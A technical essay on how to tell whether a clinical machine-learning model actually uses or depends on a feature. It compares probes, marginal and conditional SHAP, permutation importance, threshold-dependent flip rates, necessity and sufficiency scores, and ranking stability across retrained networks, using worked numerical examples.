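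They then did the same with a network trained only on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, and got 0.77, 0.79 and 0.78. That network was not trained on X-rays, so it cannot have learned any link between race and disease. Even a network with random weights gave 0.67 to 0.75. The probe detects something about the images that remains after almost any processing, so its success is very little evidence of what the disease network does.

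Newer image networks also encode patients' sex and race. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), probes on DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, predicted sex and race from chest X-rays with AUROCs of 0.98 and 0.76. Probes on RAD-DINO, a network built for X-rays, reached 1.00 and 0.78.

None of this proves that disease networks ignore race. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that their network used it, but its output for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) remained shifted for Black patients after they balanced the test set for race, age and disease frequency. The similarity to an ImageNet network suggests that training on disease added little racial information, but the prediction layer could still use what was already there. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) therefore goes a little too far in taking the similarity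 as a sign that racial shortcuts play a minor part, if any.

A failed probe may not rule out that the model uses a feature, although Glocker and colleagues imply that it would when they compare the probe to a diagnostic test with perfect sensitivity and unknown specificity. Suppose a network receives haemoglobin and sex, and its last hidden layer contains a single node for anaemia, which switches on below 12 g/dL in women and below 13 g/dL in men. If anaemia is equally common in both sexes, no probe can recover sex from that node, but changing the recorded sex of a woman with 12.5 g/dL still changes the output.

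Intervening on a network gives better evidence that it uses a feature than reading the feature from it with a probe. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes experiments that removed groups of internal features from language models. Removing features that only the probe relied on changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour, whereas removing features that both relied on often reversed the model's output.

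A large gap between a probe's performance and that of the model's answers is more ambiguous. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), probes on a language model reached an AUROC of 0.982, while the model's own output had a sensitivity of only 0.451. The model may have ignored most of the information the probes detected. But a model that ranks cases almost perfectly and applies too strict a cut-off would also miss more than half of the positives, so these two figures alone are not enough to tell which happened.

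Intervening on a feature is simple in tabular data, because you only have to edit a column. Choosing the replacement value is harder.

### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compare two ways of filling in the features that SHAP treats as absent. Marginal SHAP takes the absent values from reference patients without regard to the values already known. Conditional SHAP takes them from the distribution that fits the known values, so that a tall patient gets a plausible weight for a tall person. (Chen and colleagues call the two versions interventional and observational.) With u(S) again standing for the average output when only the features in S are known:

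marginal: u(S) = E[M(x_S, X_rest)]

conditional: u(S) = E[M(X) | X_S = x_S]

Suppose that x₁ is waist circumference and x₂ is body mass index (BMI), both standard normal, with a correlation of 0.8. The model outputs x₁ and ignores BMI. When neither feature is known, the average output is 0. When waist circumference is known, the average output is x₁, whether or not BMI is also known. Marginal and conditional SHAP differ only when BMI is known and waist circumference is not. In that case, marginal SHAP gives an average output of 0, while conditional SHAP gives 0.8x₂, because people with a higher BMI tend to have a larger waist.

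Averaging over the two orders in which the features can arrive gives the SHAP values:

| | Waist (x₁) | BMI (x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP value | x₁ | 0 |
| Marginal, mean absolute | 0.80 | 0 |
| Conditional SHAP value | x₁ − 0.4x₂ | 0.4x₂ |
| Conditional, mean absolute | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Conditional SHAP thus gives BMI more than half as much importance as waist, even though the model does not contain BMI. Suppose a patient has an average waist but a BMI two standard deviations above the mean. The model's output for her is exactly average, and marginal SHAP gives both features zero. Conditional SHAP gives BMI +0.8 because a high BMI predicts a large waist, and gives waist −0.8 because hers is smaller than her BMI predicts. These values correctly describe the relationship between the two measurements, but changing the BMI in her record would not change her predicted risk.

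Chen and colleagues produced the same effect with real data. They used a linear model of age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference to predict death within five years for 25,535 people in an American health survey. When they added BMI to the list of features to explain, but not to the model, conditional SHAP gave it importance and reduced the relative importance of the other features, so this kind of ranking can change even if the model stays the same.

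The case for marginal SHAP is strongest when someone wants to know what drives a particular model. Chen and colleagues use the example of a loan applicant who wants to lower her predicted risk of default. They ranked each applicant's features by both versions of SHAP, set up to ten features to their average values in that order, and found that the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk much more. The experiment illustrates what marginal SHAP measures more than it tests the method, because the result was nearly guaranteed. In a linear model, the marginal SHAP value of a feature is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the output falls when the feature is set to its average.

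The case for conditional SHAP is strongest when the model is only a tool for learning about the world. Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. A dropped gene can still be a cause of the response, even though the model doesn't use it. Conditional SHAP gives such genes some of the credit, so its ranking recovered more of the 40 than marginal SHAP's did.

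However, conditional SHAP gives credit to any correlated gene, even one that has no effect. It is also slow to compute. Chen and colleagues achieved similar results by applying marginal SHAP to an elastic net, a linear model that shares weight among correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP a source of controversy. Chen and colleagues list several of its supporters of each version as supporters of the other. Marginal SHAP is better for judging whether a model uses a feature, because it always gives zero to a feature that the model ignores. A clinical paper that reports conditional SHAP values cannot cite a feature's high rank as evidence that the network uses it.

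### Patients who could not exist

Marginal SHAP and ordinary permutation importance have the opposite weakness. When features are correlated, both run the network on many patients unlike anyone in the data.

In the waist and BMI example, the two standardised values differ by more than 1.26 in about 5% of real patients, but in 37% after one column is shuffled. The network's training data contained few such combinations, so its output for them depends on how it happens to extrapolate.

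Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, showed how much correlation between features can distort a permutation importance ranking. A later version, written with Zhou, is titled *Unrestricted Permutation Forces Extrapolation*. They simulated an outcome as a weighted sum of ten features, so the correct order was known. Features 1 to 5 each had a coefficient of 1, and feature 9 had one of 1.2. When all the features were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly for networks with 20 hidden nodes. When features 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.9, both ranked above features 3 to 5, and often above feature 9.

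Linear regression on the same data ranked the features correctly, so the problem requires a flexible model as well as correlated features. In a further simulation, Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on an outcome that depended on only one of two correlated features. Predictions varied much more between networks in regions far from the data, where shuffling places many patients.

The inflated score still accurately describes how the network responds to the shuffled records, which may be useful to a developer who worries about data entry errors. But it gives little information about how the network responds to the patients it will be used on. An investigator who cares about those patients should count a feature as used only if the output changes between values that a patient could plausibly have.

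Conditional permutation builds in this restriction. In one version, the investigator predicts the feature from all the others, shuffles only the prediction errors among patients, and adds them back to the predictions. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, show that this can still produce values outside the range of the data. They first convert each feature to a normal distribution by rank, shuffle the errors on that scale, and convert the results back. If the features follow a Gaussian copula, meaning that they are jointly normal after this conversion, the artificial patients this creates have the same distribution as the real ones.

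Conditional permutation measures only the information that a feature adds to the others. Suppose that the outcome equals waist circumference and that the model predicts it perfectly from waist alone, again with a correlation of 0.8 between waist and BMI. Under squared error, ordinary permutation gives waist a score of 2 and conditional permutation gives it 0.72. Both give BMI zero. Conditional permutation, unlike conditional SHAP, never credits a feature that the model ignores, but it can give almost no credit to a feature on which the model relies heavily. Haemoglobin would score close to zero if the network also received haematocrit, even if haemoglobin affected every prediction.

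The method also needs a second model to describe how the features depend on each other, and mistakes in that model carry over into the scores. A Gaussian copula, for example, may poorly describe yes-or-no findings or a blood test that doctors order only for some patients.

Another reply is to treat correlated features as a group. Hooker and Mentch consider removing or shuffling pairs of features together, then retraining the model, the most reliable check they know for importance masked by correlation. Even without retraining, a joint shuffle gives information that single-feature scores don't. If the outcome is the sum of waist and BMI, and the model again predicts it perfectly, ordinary permutation gives each feature a score of 2 and conditional permutation gives each 0.72. Shuffling the two columns together, so that each patient receives both values from the same other patient, gives 7.2.

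A grouped score does not show how the features within the group rank, and someone has to decide which features belong together. If the blood count forms one group and the kidney tests another, shuffling the blood count can still produce impossible combinations of results, because kidney disease causes anaemia.

### An inference from first-layer weights

Some researchers infer that a model uses a feature from the model's weights, without changing any inputs. Shah, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *GRC-ProbNet*, built a classifier that distinguishes healthy from diseased hearts on CT scans. Five networks outline seven structures of the heart, and a multilayer perceptron receives 770 measurements of the structures' texture, shape and position. Shah and colleagues also gave it up to seven features that describe how uncertain the outlines are. The first-layer weights for these uncertainty features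 had an average magnitude of 0.0929, compared with 0.0683 for all features. They concluded that the classifier had learned to use the uncertainty and that the uncertainty carried signal rather than noise.

The comparison is valid only if the inputs are on a similar scale. The average uncertainty of an outline can hardly exceed 2, whereas the volume of a heart chamber may be 100,000 cubic millimetres. Without rescaling, an uncertainty of 0.5 with a weight of 0.0929 would add about 0.05 to a hidden node, and the volume with a weight of 0.0683 would add 6,830. Standardising the inputs would remove this problem. It is routine, and Shah and colleagues may well have done it, but their paper does not describe any scaling of the classifier's inputs. *Cardiovascular disease classification using radiomics and geometric features from cardiac CT* (Mittal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), which presents the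 earlier version of the classifier, does not describe any either.

The inference also assumes that later layers pass the signal on. Shah and colleagues let an automatic search choose between 1 and 12 hidden layers, but report weights only for the first. A large first-layer weight may lead to a node that has almost no effect on the next layer, or the paths from a feature may cancel, as they nearly did in the comparison of Garson's and Olden's methods. The paper also provides no baseline for noise. Even an irrelevant input has weights, which come from their random starting values and from chance patterns in 40 scans. Adding seven columns of random numbers and comparing their weights would have shown how large the weights of irrelevant inputs can be.

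The classifier's performance does not establish that it uses the uncertainty features. The best version with these features had an AUROC of 92.92%, compared with 91.25% without them. Shah and colleagues averaged over 15 test sets, each containing four healthy and four diseased hearts, which make 16 pairs of one healthy and one diseased heart. The improvement amounts to 223 correctly ordered pairs out of 240 instead of 219. Of the six ways they tried to encode the uncertainty, two raised the AUROC, one left it unchanged and three lowered it.

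The network probably uses the uncertainty features in the strict sense, because nearly every input has some effect on the output. Whether the effect is large enough to matter is still unknown. One could test this directly, without retraining, by shuffling the seven columns together among the held-out scans and measuring how much the outputs change.

### Asthma in the pneumonia data

Even solid proof that a network uses an informative feature would not make the feature safe to act on. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) describes the standard example, a mid-1990s project that tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. The most accurate models were neural networks, which reached an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

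Another team on the project was testing a method that learns readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real. Doctors thought these patients were in great danger and often sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner.

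The investigators inferred from the rule learner that the networks had learned the same pattern. This was very plausible, though nobody seems to have measured how the networks responded to asthma. Logistic regression had learned the pattern too, but anyone could see the negative coefficient and correct it. The investigators could also have repaired the networks, for example by retraining them without the asthma feature. They rejected the networks because they did not know what other patterns of this kind the networks contained, and chose the less accurate logistic regression.

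Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the data sets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. They fitted an additive model, which gives each feature its own curve, plus a few terms for pairs of features. Its AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The curves showed the asthma effect again, and also a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps for the same reason. The rule learner had not found the chest pain effect, but the developers of the additive model believe the old neural network had learned it, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

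The additive model clearly used asthma, and asthma's association with survival was real. But the association held only as long as doctors treated asthma as an emergency, and the project was meant to let a model help decide who needed the hospital. A global importance ranking would probably not have exposed this danger, because the usual scores omit the direction of an effect. Asthma would have appeared as one respiratory condition among several, and a lung specialist might have found its rank reassuring.

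Deleting the asthma column might not have removed the effect either. The records also included wheezing and chronic lung disease, and a retrained network could have used these to partly reconstruct who had asthma.

Whether the pattern is a fault depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired model a good one for a health insurer, which only needs to predict how patients will fare under their usual care. If a hospital used the same model to decide whom to send home, it would withhold that care from the kind of patients who had survived because of it.

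## When a feature counts as decisive

A hospital that used the pneumonia model would need to choose a risk level above which it admits patients. Asthma lowers the predicted risk of everyone who has it, but it is decisive only for patients whose risk it lowers from above that level to below it, because only their admission decision changes.

A feature is decisive for a patient, at a given decision threshold, if replacing its value with a given alternative would move the patient to the other class. Formally, the feature is decisive if exactly one of M(a, z) and M(b, z) reaches t, where M is the model's output, a is the patient's own value, b is the alternative, z is the patient's other features and t is the threshold.

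Whether a feature counts as decisive depends on the alternative value as well as the threshold. The earlier model was logit = −3 + 0.5A + 6R, where A is a laboratory value in standard deviations from its mean and R is a finding that 1% of patients have. A patient without R whose A is 1 has a predicted risk of 7.6%. Her predicted risk would be 6.0% if A were 0.5, and 4.7% if A were 0. With a threshold of 5%, lowering A to 0 reclassifies her, but lowering it to 0.5 does not. With a threshold of 50%, neither change reclassifies her.

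A feature's flip rate is the share of patients in a group whose predicted class changes when an investigator replaces the feature's value according to a stated rule. Computing it, like testing whether the model uses a feature, doesn't require knowing which patients fell ill.

### The same model at two thresholds

At a 50% threshold, the model classifies a patient as positive when the logit is at least 0. A patient without R would need an A of at least 6 to be classified as positive, which occurs about once in a billion patients, and a patient with R would need an A below −6 to be classified as negative. R therefore determines the classification for every plausible value of A. Yet A has the higher mean absolute SHAP value, at 0.40 against 0.12 for R.

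R's own flip rate depends heavily on the replacement rule. If each patient receives the value of a randomly chosen patient, the predicted class changes for only 1.98% of patients, mainly because the finding is rare and so most pairs of patients have the same value. If each patient receives the opposite value, the predicted class changes for all of them, which reflects how the model responds to the finding.

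At a 5% threshold, the logit only has to reach −2.94. Patients with R are still classified as positive whatever their value of A. Among patients without R, A now determines the class, and the 46% whose A is above 0.11 are now classified as positive.

| | A | R |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP (logit), whatever the threshold | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 50% threshold: class changes with a random patient's value | 0% | 1.98% |
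| 50% threshold: some plausible value would change the class | 0% | 100% |
| 5% threshold: class changes with a random patient's value | 49% | 1.1% |
| 5% threshold: some plausible value would change the class | 99% | 54% |

A hospital that lowered its threshold from 50% to 5% would change which feature decides most of its classifications. The SHAP ranking would stay the same, because its calculation does not use the threshold.

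An investigator can account for the threshold by computing SHAP values for the class, coded as 0 or 1, instead of the logit. The mean absolute values are 0 for A and 0.020 for R at a 50% threshold, and 0.49 and 0.011 at 5%. These figures are almost identical to the flip rates with a random patient's value. However, with a 50% threshold, a feature gets no credit for raising a risk from 6% to 49%, which a doctor would want to know about.

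### Necessary values and sufficient values

A value is necessary for a patient's classification if the classification would change without it. It is sufficient if the classification would stay the same whatever the other values were. At the 50% threshold, the presence of R is both necessary and sufficient for a positive classification, as long as A stays within its plausible range.

At the 5% threshold, a value can be necessary or sufficient for a classification without being both. If a patient has R and an A of 1, either value is sufficient to make her positive, but neither is necessary, because if she lost one, the other would keep her above the threshold. If a patient is negative because she has a low A and lacks R, both values are necessary and neither is sufficient.

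People who explain events also have to choose between necessary and sufficient causes. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science research on explanation, gives the example of a beetle whose wings grow unusually long at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. The philosopher Lipton would explain the long wings by the temperature, because it is necessary and neither mutation is. Woodward, also a philosopher, argues that people also prefer causes that produce the effect without help from other causes. A doctor who wants to know what would change a patient's classification needs to know which values are necessary for it. If she wants to know whether one abnormal result is enough to determine the classification, whatever the outstanding tests show, she should check whether that result is sufficient.

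A search for features that are both sufficient and necessary has to trade one property against the other. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) combines the two in a single problem, weighting sufficiency by α and necessity by 1 − α. If the best set of features has a combined shortfall of ε, it falls short of sufficiency by at most ε/α and of necessity by at most ε/(1 − α). With ε = 0.05 and equal weights, both limits are 0.10. With α = 0.9, the limit is 0.056 for sufficiency but 0.50 for necessity, which is a very weak guarantee.

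### From "ranked first" to "drives the diagnosis"

A reader who concludes that lactate drives the diagnosis because it tops a ranking is making three assumptions: that the feature with the largest average effect on the output also has the largest effect on decisions, that the average effect applies to the patient in question, and that a feature has the same effect in combination with other features as it has alone.

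A's average effect size is a poor guide to its influence on decisions at the 50% threshold, because its many small effects occur too far from the threshold to change them. Average size is a safer guide when features have similar distributions. If two features are independent and normally distributed and the model adds up their effects on the logit, the one with the larger coefficient has both the higher mean absolute SHAP and the higher flip rate, at any threshold. Clinical data usually mix common measurements with rare findings, so a ranking of features by average size needs a separate check of how they affect decisions.

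Even a high flip rate may not apply to a particular patient. At the 5% threshold, replacing each patient's value of A with another patient's, chosen at random, reclassifies 49% of patients, but for a patient with R, no plausible value of A changes the classification. The same problem arises with the eight variables in Baxt's network that have two clusters of effects. Checking an individual case takes only one extra prediction, with the alternative value in that patient's record.

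The assumption about combinations can fail in both directions. A patient with a low A and no R is negative at the 5% threshold. Raising A to 1 would make her positive, but if she also acquired R, the rise in A would make no difference, because R alone would make her positive. In a patient with both R and a high A, changing either one alone doesn't affect the classification, but changing both makes her negative. Testing only single changes would therefore suggest that neither feature matters to her classification. This is a practical problem because a deteriorating patient's values tend to change together. It is also one reason Baxt warned against judging variables in isolation.

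### Scores for necessity and sufficiency

Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, turn the two notions into probabilities. For a condition c, such as "R is present", and a class y:

sufficiency = P(the model outputs y, given that c holds)

necessity = P(c holds, given that the model outputs y)

Sufficiency and necessity can be compared to the precision and recall of a rule that predicts the model's output from c. At the 50% threshold, the presence of R scores 1 on both for the positive class. At the 5% threshold, its sufficiency is still 1, but its necessity is 0.02 because only 2 in 100 positive patients have R.

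This kind of necessity differs from the one defined above. At the 5% threshold, removing R would reclassify 54% of the patients who have it, so R's necessity is 0.02 or 0.54, depending on the definition. Watson and colleagues recognise the difference and treat the 0.54 as a kind of sufficiency, because the absence of R is enough to produce the other class.

Their software, LENS, searches for the smallest sets of conditions whose sufficiency reaches a chosen level. In one test, Watson and colleagues kept the values of the features that SHAP ranked highest for a prediction and filled in the rest from reference cases. They measured how often the model still gave the original class, then did the same for the best set of the same size that LENS found. The LENS sets preserved the class more often at every size from one to nine, on 50 loan applicants and 25 emails. This is expected because LENS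 chooses its sets by the measure used in the comparison, but it shows that the top few features in a SHAP ranking may not be the few that best preserve the classification.

They also tested a network that classifies film reviews, which wrongly labelled "read book forget movie" as positive. The words "read", "forget" and "movie" were together enough to keep the label positive, but replacing any one of them with a neutral word made it negative. A list of single-word scores would not show that the positive label depended on all three.

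LENS has to examine every combination of features, which quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows. Watson and colleagues recommend first merging the inputs into a few meaningful groups, as they did when they reduced each email to about ten components.

Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021), in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, stay closer to the definition of decisive. Their system, LEWIS, compares a value x with an alternative x′:

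- Necessity is the probability that people who have x and a positive decision would have received a negative one with x′.
- Sufficiency is the probability that people who have x′ and a negative decision would have received a positive one with x.
- A combined score gives the probability, over the whole group, that the decision would be positive with x and negative with x′.

In their example of a loan model, one successful applicant's credit history has a necessity of 53%, meaning that the model would have rejected him with that probability if his history had been worse. In the two-feature model, R has a necessity and a sufficiency of 1 at the 50% threshold. At 5%, its necessity falls to 0.54 and its sufficiency stays at 1. When an A one standard deviation above the mean is compared with one standard deviation below, both scores are 0 at the 50% threshold, but at 5% necessity is 0.99 and sufficiency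 is 1. These scores depend on the threshold, as a measure of decisiveness should. But R has a sufficiency of 1 even though hardly anyone has it, so a reader also needs to know how common each value is.

LEWIS can compute the scores for everyone, for a subgroup or for one person. For each feature, it reports the highest score across all pairs of that feature's values. A feature could therefore rank high because of an extreme value that few patients have.

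Galhotra and colleagues also let a change in one feature alter the others. If a patient did not have kidney failure, her creatinine would be lower too. LEWIS estimates how the model would have classified her with both changes, whereas editing one column shows how it would classify a record with only that column changed. The LEWIS estimate requires a causal diagram of which features affect which. Computing exact scores from past data also requires that raising a feature never turns a positive decision into a negative one. Without this assumption, the data give only upper and lower limits on the scores. Many laboratory values violate the assumption. Potassium, for example, is dangerous when it is either very low or very high.

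In *Explainable Counterfactual Reasoning in Depression Medication Selection at Multi-Levels (Personalized and Population)*, Qin, Chignell and colleagues (2025) ranked symptoms globally by altering patient records until a model's recommendation changed. The model, a random forest with an accuracy of 0.85, uses 17 symptoms to choose between two types of antidepressant, SSRIs and SNRIs. For each patient, software generated several altered records for which the model recommended the other type. A symptom's local importance is how often the software changed it in those records, and its global importance is the sum of its local importance across patients.

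Such a ranking describes decisions, but it also depends on the software's settings. Investigators choose by hand how much weight the software gives to keeping changes small and how much to making the altered records varied. The software may also change a symptom that did not need to change. The altered records show how the model responds to symptoms. They do not show why doctors prescribe one drug or the other, because Qin and colleagues' data come from ten randomised trials, in which chance rather than symptoms determined who got which drug. Qin and colleagues nonetheless present their method as a way to assess how symptoms causally influence prescribing.

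### Can Shapley values favour an irrelevant feature?

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) argue in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* that even exact Shapley values can mislead. They look for sets of feature values that guarantee a patient's class and contain nothing superfluous. A feature is relevant to the classification if it belongs to at least one such set, and irrelevant otherwise.

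One of their examples has three yes-or-no features. The output equals the second feature if the first is present and the third if it is absent. In a clinical version, a model might use troponin for patients with a pacemaker and the ECG for everyone else. It would classify a patient with a pacemaker, normal troponin and an abnormal ECG as negative. Her ECG is irrelevant because the pacemaker and normal troponin guarantee that result. But if all eight combinations of values are equally common, the SHAP value of the ECG is 1/8. All of it comes from subsets in which SHAP treats pacemaker status as unknown.

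The opposite error occurs in a patient who has a pacemaker, raised troponin and an abnormal ECG. The pacemaker and raised troponin together guarantee her positive result, so the pacemaker is relevant, but its SHAP value is 0. This zero is easier to defend, because if the pacemaker were removed from her record, the model would still classify her as positive based on her abnormal ECG. Relevance in this sense is weaker than decisiveness, since it includes features that matter only in combination with others.

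An irrelevant feature can also outrank a relevant one. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two yes-or-no features. If feature 1 is present, the output is 1 whether or not feature 2 is present. If feature 1 is absent, the output is 1.5 with feature 2 and −0.5 without it. All four combinations are equally common, so the average output is 0.75. When both features are present, learning feature 1 first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, while learning it second lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1. The two effects cancel, so feature 1 gets a SHAP value of 0, although it determines the output by itself. Feature 2 gets 0.25, although changing it would have no effect here.

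*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such reversals can occur in yes-or-no classifiers with any number of features.

Global rankings can be misleading for the same reason as the single-patient explanations in these examples. In the pacemaker model, changing any one of the three features alters the class for four of the eight possible patients. Mean absolute SHAP is 0.25 for both troponin and the ECG but 0.125 for the pacemaker, so the pacemaker ranks last even though it is decisive as often as the others. These SHAP values already explain the class rather than the logit, so switching from the logit to the class, which worked for A and R, does not always solve the problem.

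Approximating Shapley values can also put features in the wrong order. Huang and Marques-Silva compared the SHAP software's rankings with exact Shapley rankings in 3,200 cases from six datasets with yes-or-no features. The software ranked all the features correctly in only 3.5% of cases, and put more than eight pairs in the wrong order in about 30%.

The main defence of SHAP is that it measures something other than relevance. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), which is critical of SHAP, reports this defence and replies that a measure of importance should not give zero to a crucial feature and the highest score to a useless one. It adds that Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who proposed Shapley values for explaining predictions, promised that features with an identical influence on a prediction would receive equal contributions.

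The defence is mathematically correct, because the ECG changes the expected output in several of the situations that a Shapley value averages over. Watson and colleagues describe the same average as a feature's typical contribution to the sufficiency of a random set. But the critics are right that this average does not show which features settled a particular patient's class, although many readers think it does.

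The critics have since moved towards repairing SHAP. In 2023, Huang and Marques-Silva thought it unlikely that a corrected definition could also be fast to compute, even for some simple kinds of classifier. *The Explanation Game* (2025) still advises against existing SHAP scores where rigour is essential, but proposes keeping Shapley's rule and changing the reward it divides. In *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025) report changes to existing software that remove some of the known faults with negligible loss of speed.

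A simple reward of this kind is 1 for any set of values that guarantees the patient's class and 0 otherwise. For the pacemaker patient with normal troponin, the pacemaker and troponin then get 1/2 each, and the ECG gets 0. In the two-feature model at the 5% threshold, if a patient has both R and a high A, either value is sufficient alone, so each gets 1/2.

However, a strict guarantee has to hold for every value of the other features. At the 50% threshold, a patient with R would be classified as negative if A were −7, so R alone does not guarantee her class, and A becomes relevant. In a neural network with many continuous inputs, nearly every feature might be relevant in this sense, unless the investigator restricts each input to plausible values. It is also unclear how often SHAP reverses the order of features in real clinical networks, because the counterexamples have only a few features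 and assume that all combinations are equally common.

### Removing internal features from a clinical network

Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, intervened inside a network instead of editing its inputs. The network, FlatASCEND, takes a patient's record as a sequence of coded events and generates possible continuations. For each layer, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into simpler components. At each point in the sequence, it represents the layer's 384 activations as a combination of 16 internal features from a set of 3,072. These features are patterns in the network's activity, not inputs such as a laboratory value.

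Some internal features responded mainly to a high INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots. Warfarin, a drug that prevents clots, raises the INR, and the records that FlatASCEND generates partly reproduce this effect. If the network relies on the high-INR features to reproduce the effect, removing them should weaken it. Sainsbury and colleagues removed or reduced these features in four experiments, each with 200 patients. For comparison, they did the same to 10 to 20 randomly chosen feature sets of the same size.

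| Experiment | Change in the warfarin effect | Range for random sets |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 6, activations replaced by the autoencoder's version | +0.034 | −0.09 to +0.09 |
| Layer 6, only the removed part subtracted | −0.010 | −0.01 to +0.04 |
| Layer 9, only the removed part subtracted | −0.039 | −0.06 to +0.01 |
| Layer 9, features scaled down | −0.140 | −0.14 to +0.02 |

The warfarin effect weakened in three experiments and strengthened in one. No change fell outside the range for random sets, although two were right at its edge. Sainsbury and colleagues call the results suggestive but not formally significant.

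A null result from experiments of this size is weak evidence that the high-INR features do not matter. With ten random sets, even a change larger than those from all ten sets would have a p-value of 1/11, or 0.09. With 20 sets, the lowest possible p-value is 0.048. Lowering this limit requires more random sets, because adding patients only makes each measurement more precise.

The random sets also had large effects. In an earlier paper, the same group estimated the original warfarin effect at 0.052. If that figure holds for these 200 patients, removing the effect completely would produce a change of −0.052, which is within the random range in three of the four experiments. Only the second layer 6 experiment could have distinguished complete removal from the random sets. That experiment gives some evidence that the chosen layer 6 features do not produce the whole effect on their own. But the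 network may carry the same information elsewhere, and each copy could then be enough to produce the effect even if the others were removed.

Even a clear result would not have shown that the internal features were decisive, because the experiments measured the size of a drug effect in generated records, not whether any patient changed class.

The internal features also varied between runs of the autoencoder. Sainsbury and colleagues trained it with three random seeds on INSPECT, a set of outpatient records. Only 21% of the layer 6 features had a close match in all three runs, compared with 42% at the input layer, where many features each respond to a single type of entry. Someone who repeated the warfarin experiment with a new seed might therefore remove a substantially different set of internal features from the same clinical network.

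## Why retrained networks rank features differently

Sainsbury and colleagues retrained only their autoencoder and left FlatASCEND unchanged. Retraining a clinical network itself can change how its inputs rank. Lactate may rank first in one version and creatinine in the next, even though both versions predict equally well.

Retraining a network can change its feature ranking because the starting weights, batch order and dropout all depend on a random seed, the number that initialises the software's random choices. The sample of patients and the architecture, such as the width of the hidden layers, also affect the ranking. The explanation method involves random choices too, such as which patients SHAP uses as a reference, so the ranking can change even without retraining.

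Measuring one of these effects requires holding the others fixed. Many studies change several at once, for example by drawing a new training set with every new seed. Such studies show how much the ranking varies in total, but not what would reduce the variation.

### How to compare two rankings

Spearman's correlation is based on how far each feature moves. With d for the difference between a feature's two ranks and n for the number of features:

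r = 1 − 6 Σ d² / [n(n² − 1)]

Kendall's tau, the measure in the EEG study, compares the order of pairs of features instead. Both measures range from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. The weighted version of Kendall's tau gives more weight to pairs near the top. A pair's weight is commonly 1 divided by one feature's rank plus 1 divided by the other's, so a swap between ranks 1 and 2 counts about 31 times as much as a swap between ranks 41 and 42.

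The Jaccard overlap uses only the top k features of each ranking. It is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one. If two top-five lists share three features, they contain seven different features, and the overlap is 3/7, or 0.43.

These measures can give opposite impressions of the same pair of rankings. Suppose a network has 50 features. In one comparison, the top five swap places with the next five and the other 40 stay where they are. In another, the top five stay the same and the other 45 are randomly reordered.

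| | Top five swap with next five | Other 45 in random order |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman | 0.99 | 0.27 |
| Kendall | 0.96 | 0.19 |
| Weighted Kendall | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Jaccard overlap of top five | 0 | 1 |

In the first comparison, the two rankings have completely different top five features, despite a Spearman correlation of 0.99. The correlation is high because 40 unimportant features keep their places. In the second comparison, the top five lists are identical. A clinical paper that discusses its top five features should therefore report how stable those five are, as well as the correlation over all features.

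### One laboratory value entered twice

Suppose that a hospital's records contain the same laboratory value twice, as x₁ and x₂, along with an unrelated feature z. All are standard normal. Three networks have learned to predict the same outcome, and their mean absolute SHAP values, with marginal SHAP, are as follows:

| Network's output | x₁ | x₂ | z | Top feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + 0.6z | 0.80 | 0 | 0.48 | x₁ |
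| x₂ + 0.6z | 0 | 0.80 | 0.48 | x₂ |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 0.6z | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.48 | z |

Since x₁ and x₂ are always equal, the networks give the same output for every real patient, so no test on patient data can show which is best. Researchers call a collection of equally good models a Rashomon set. Each of the three rankings is correct for its own network, but each has a different top feature.

Drop-and-refit gives both copies a score of zero, whichever network the investigator starts from, because a new network can always use the remaining copy. These scores are stable, but a reader could wrongly take them to mean that the laboratory value is useless. If the outcome equals x₁ + 0.6z, removing both copies raises the mean squared error by 1, while removing z raises it by only 0.36. Conditional SHAP is also stable, giving each copy 0.40 and z 0.48 in all three networks, but it credits both copies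 even if the network uses only one.

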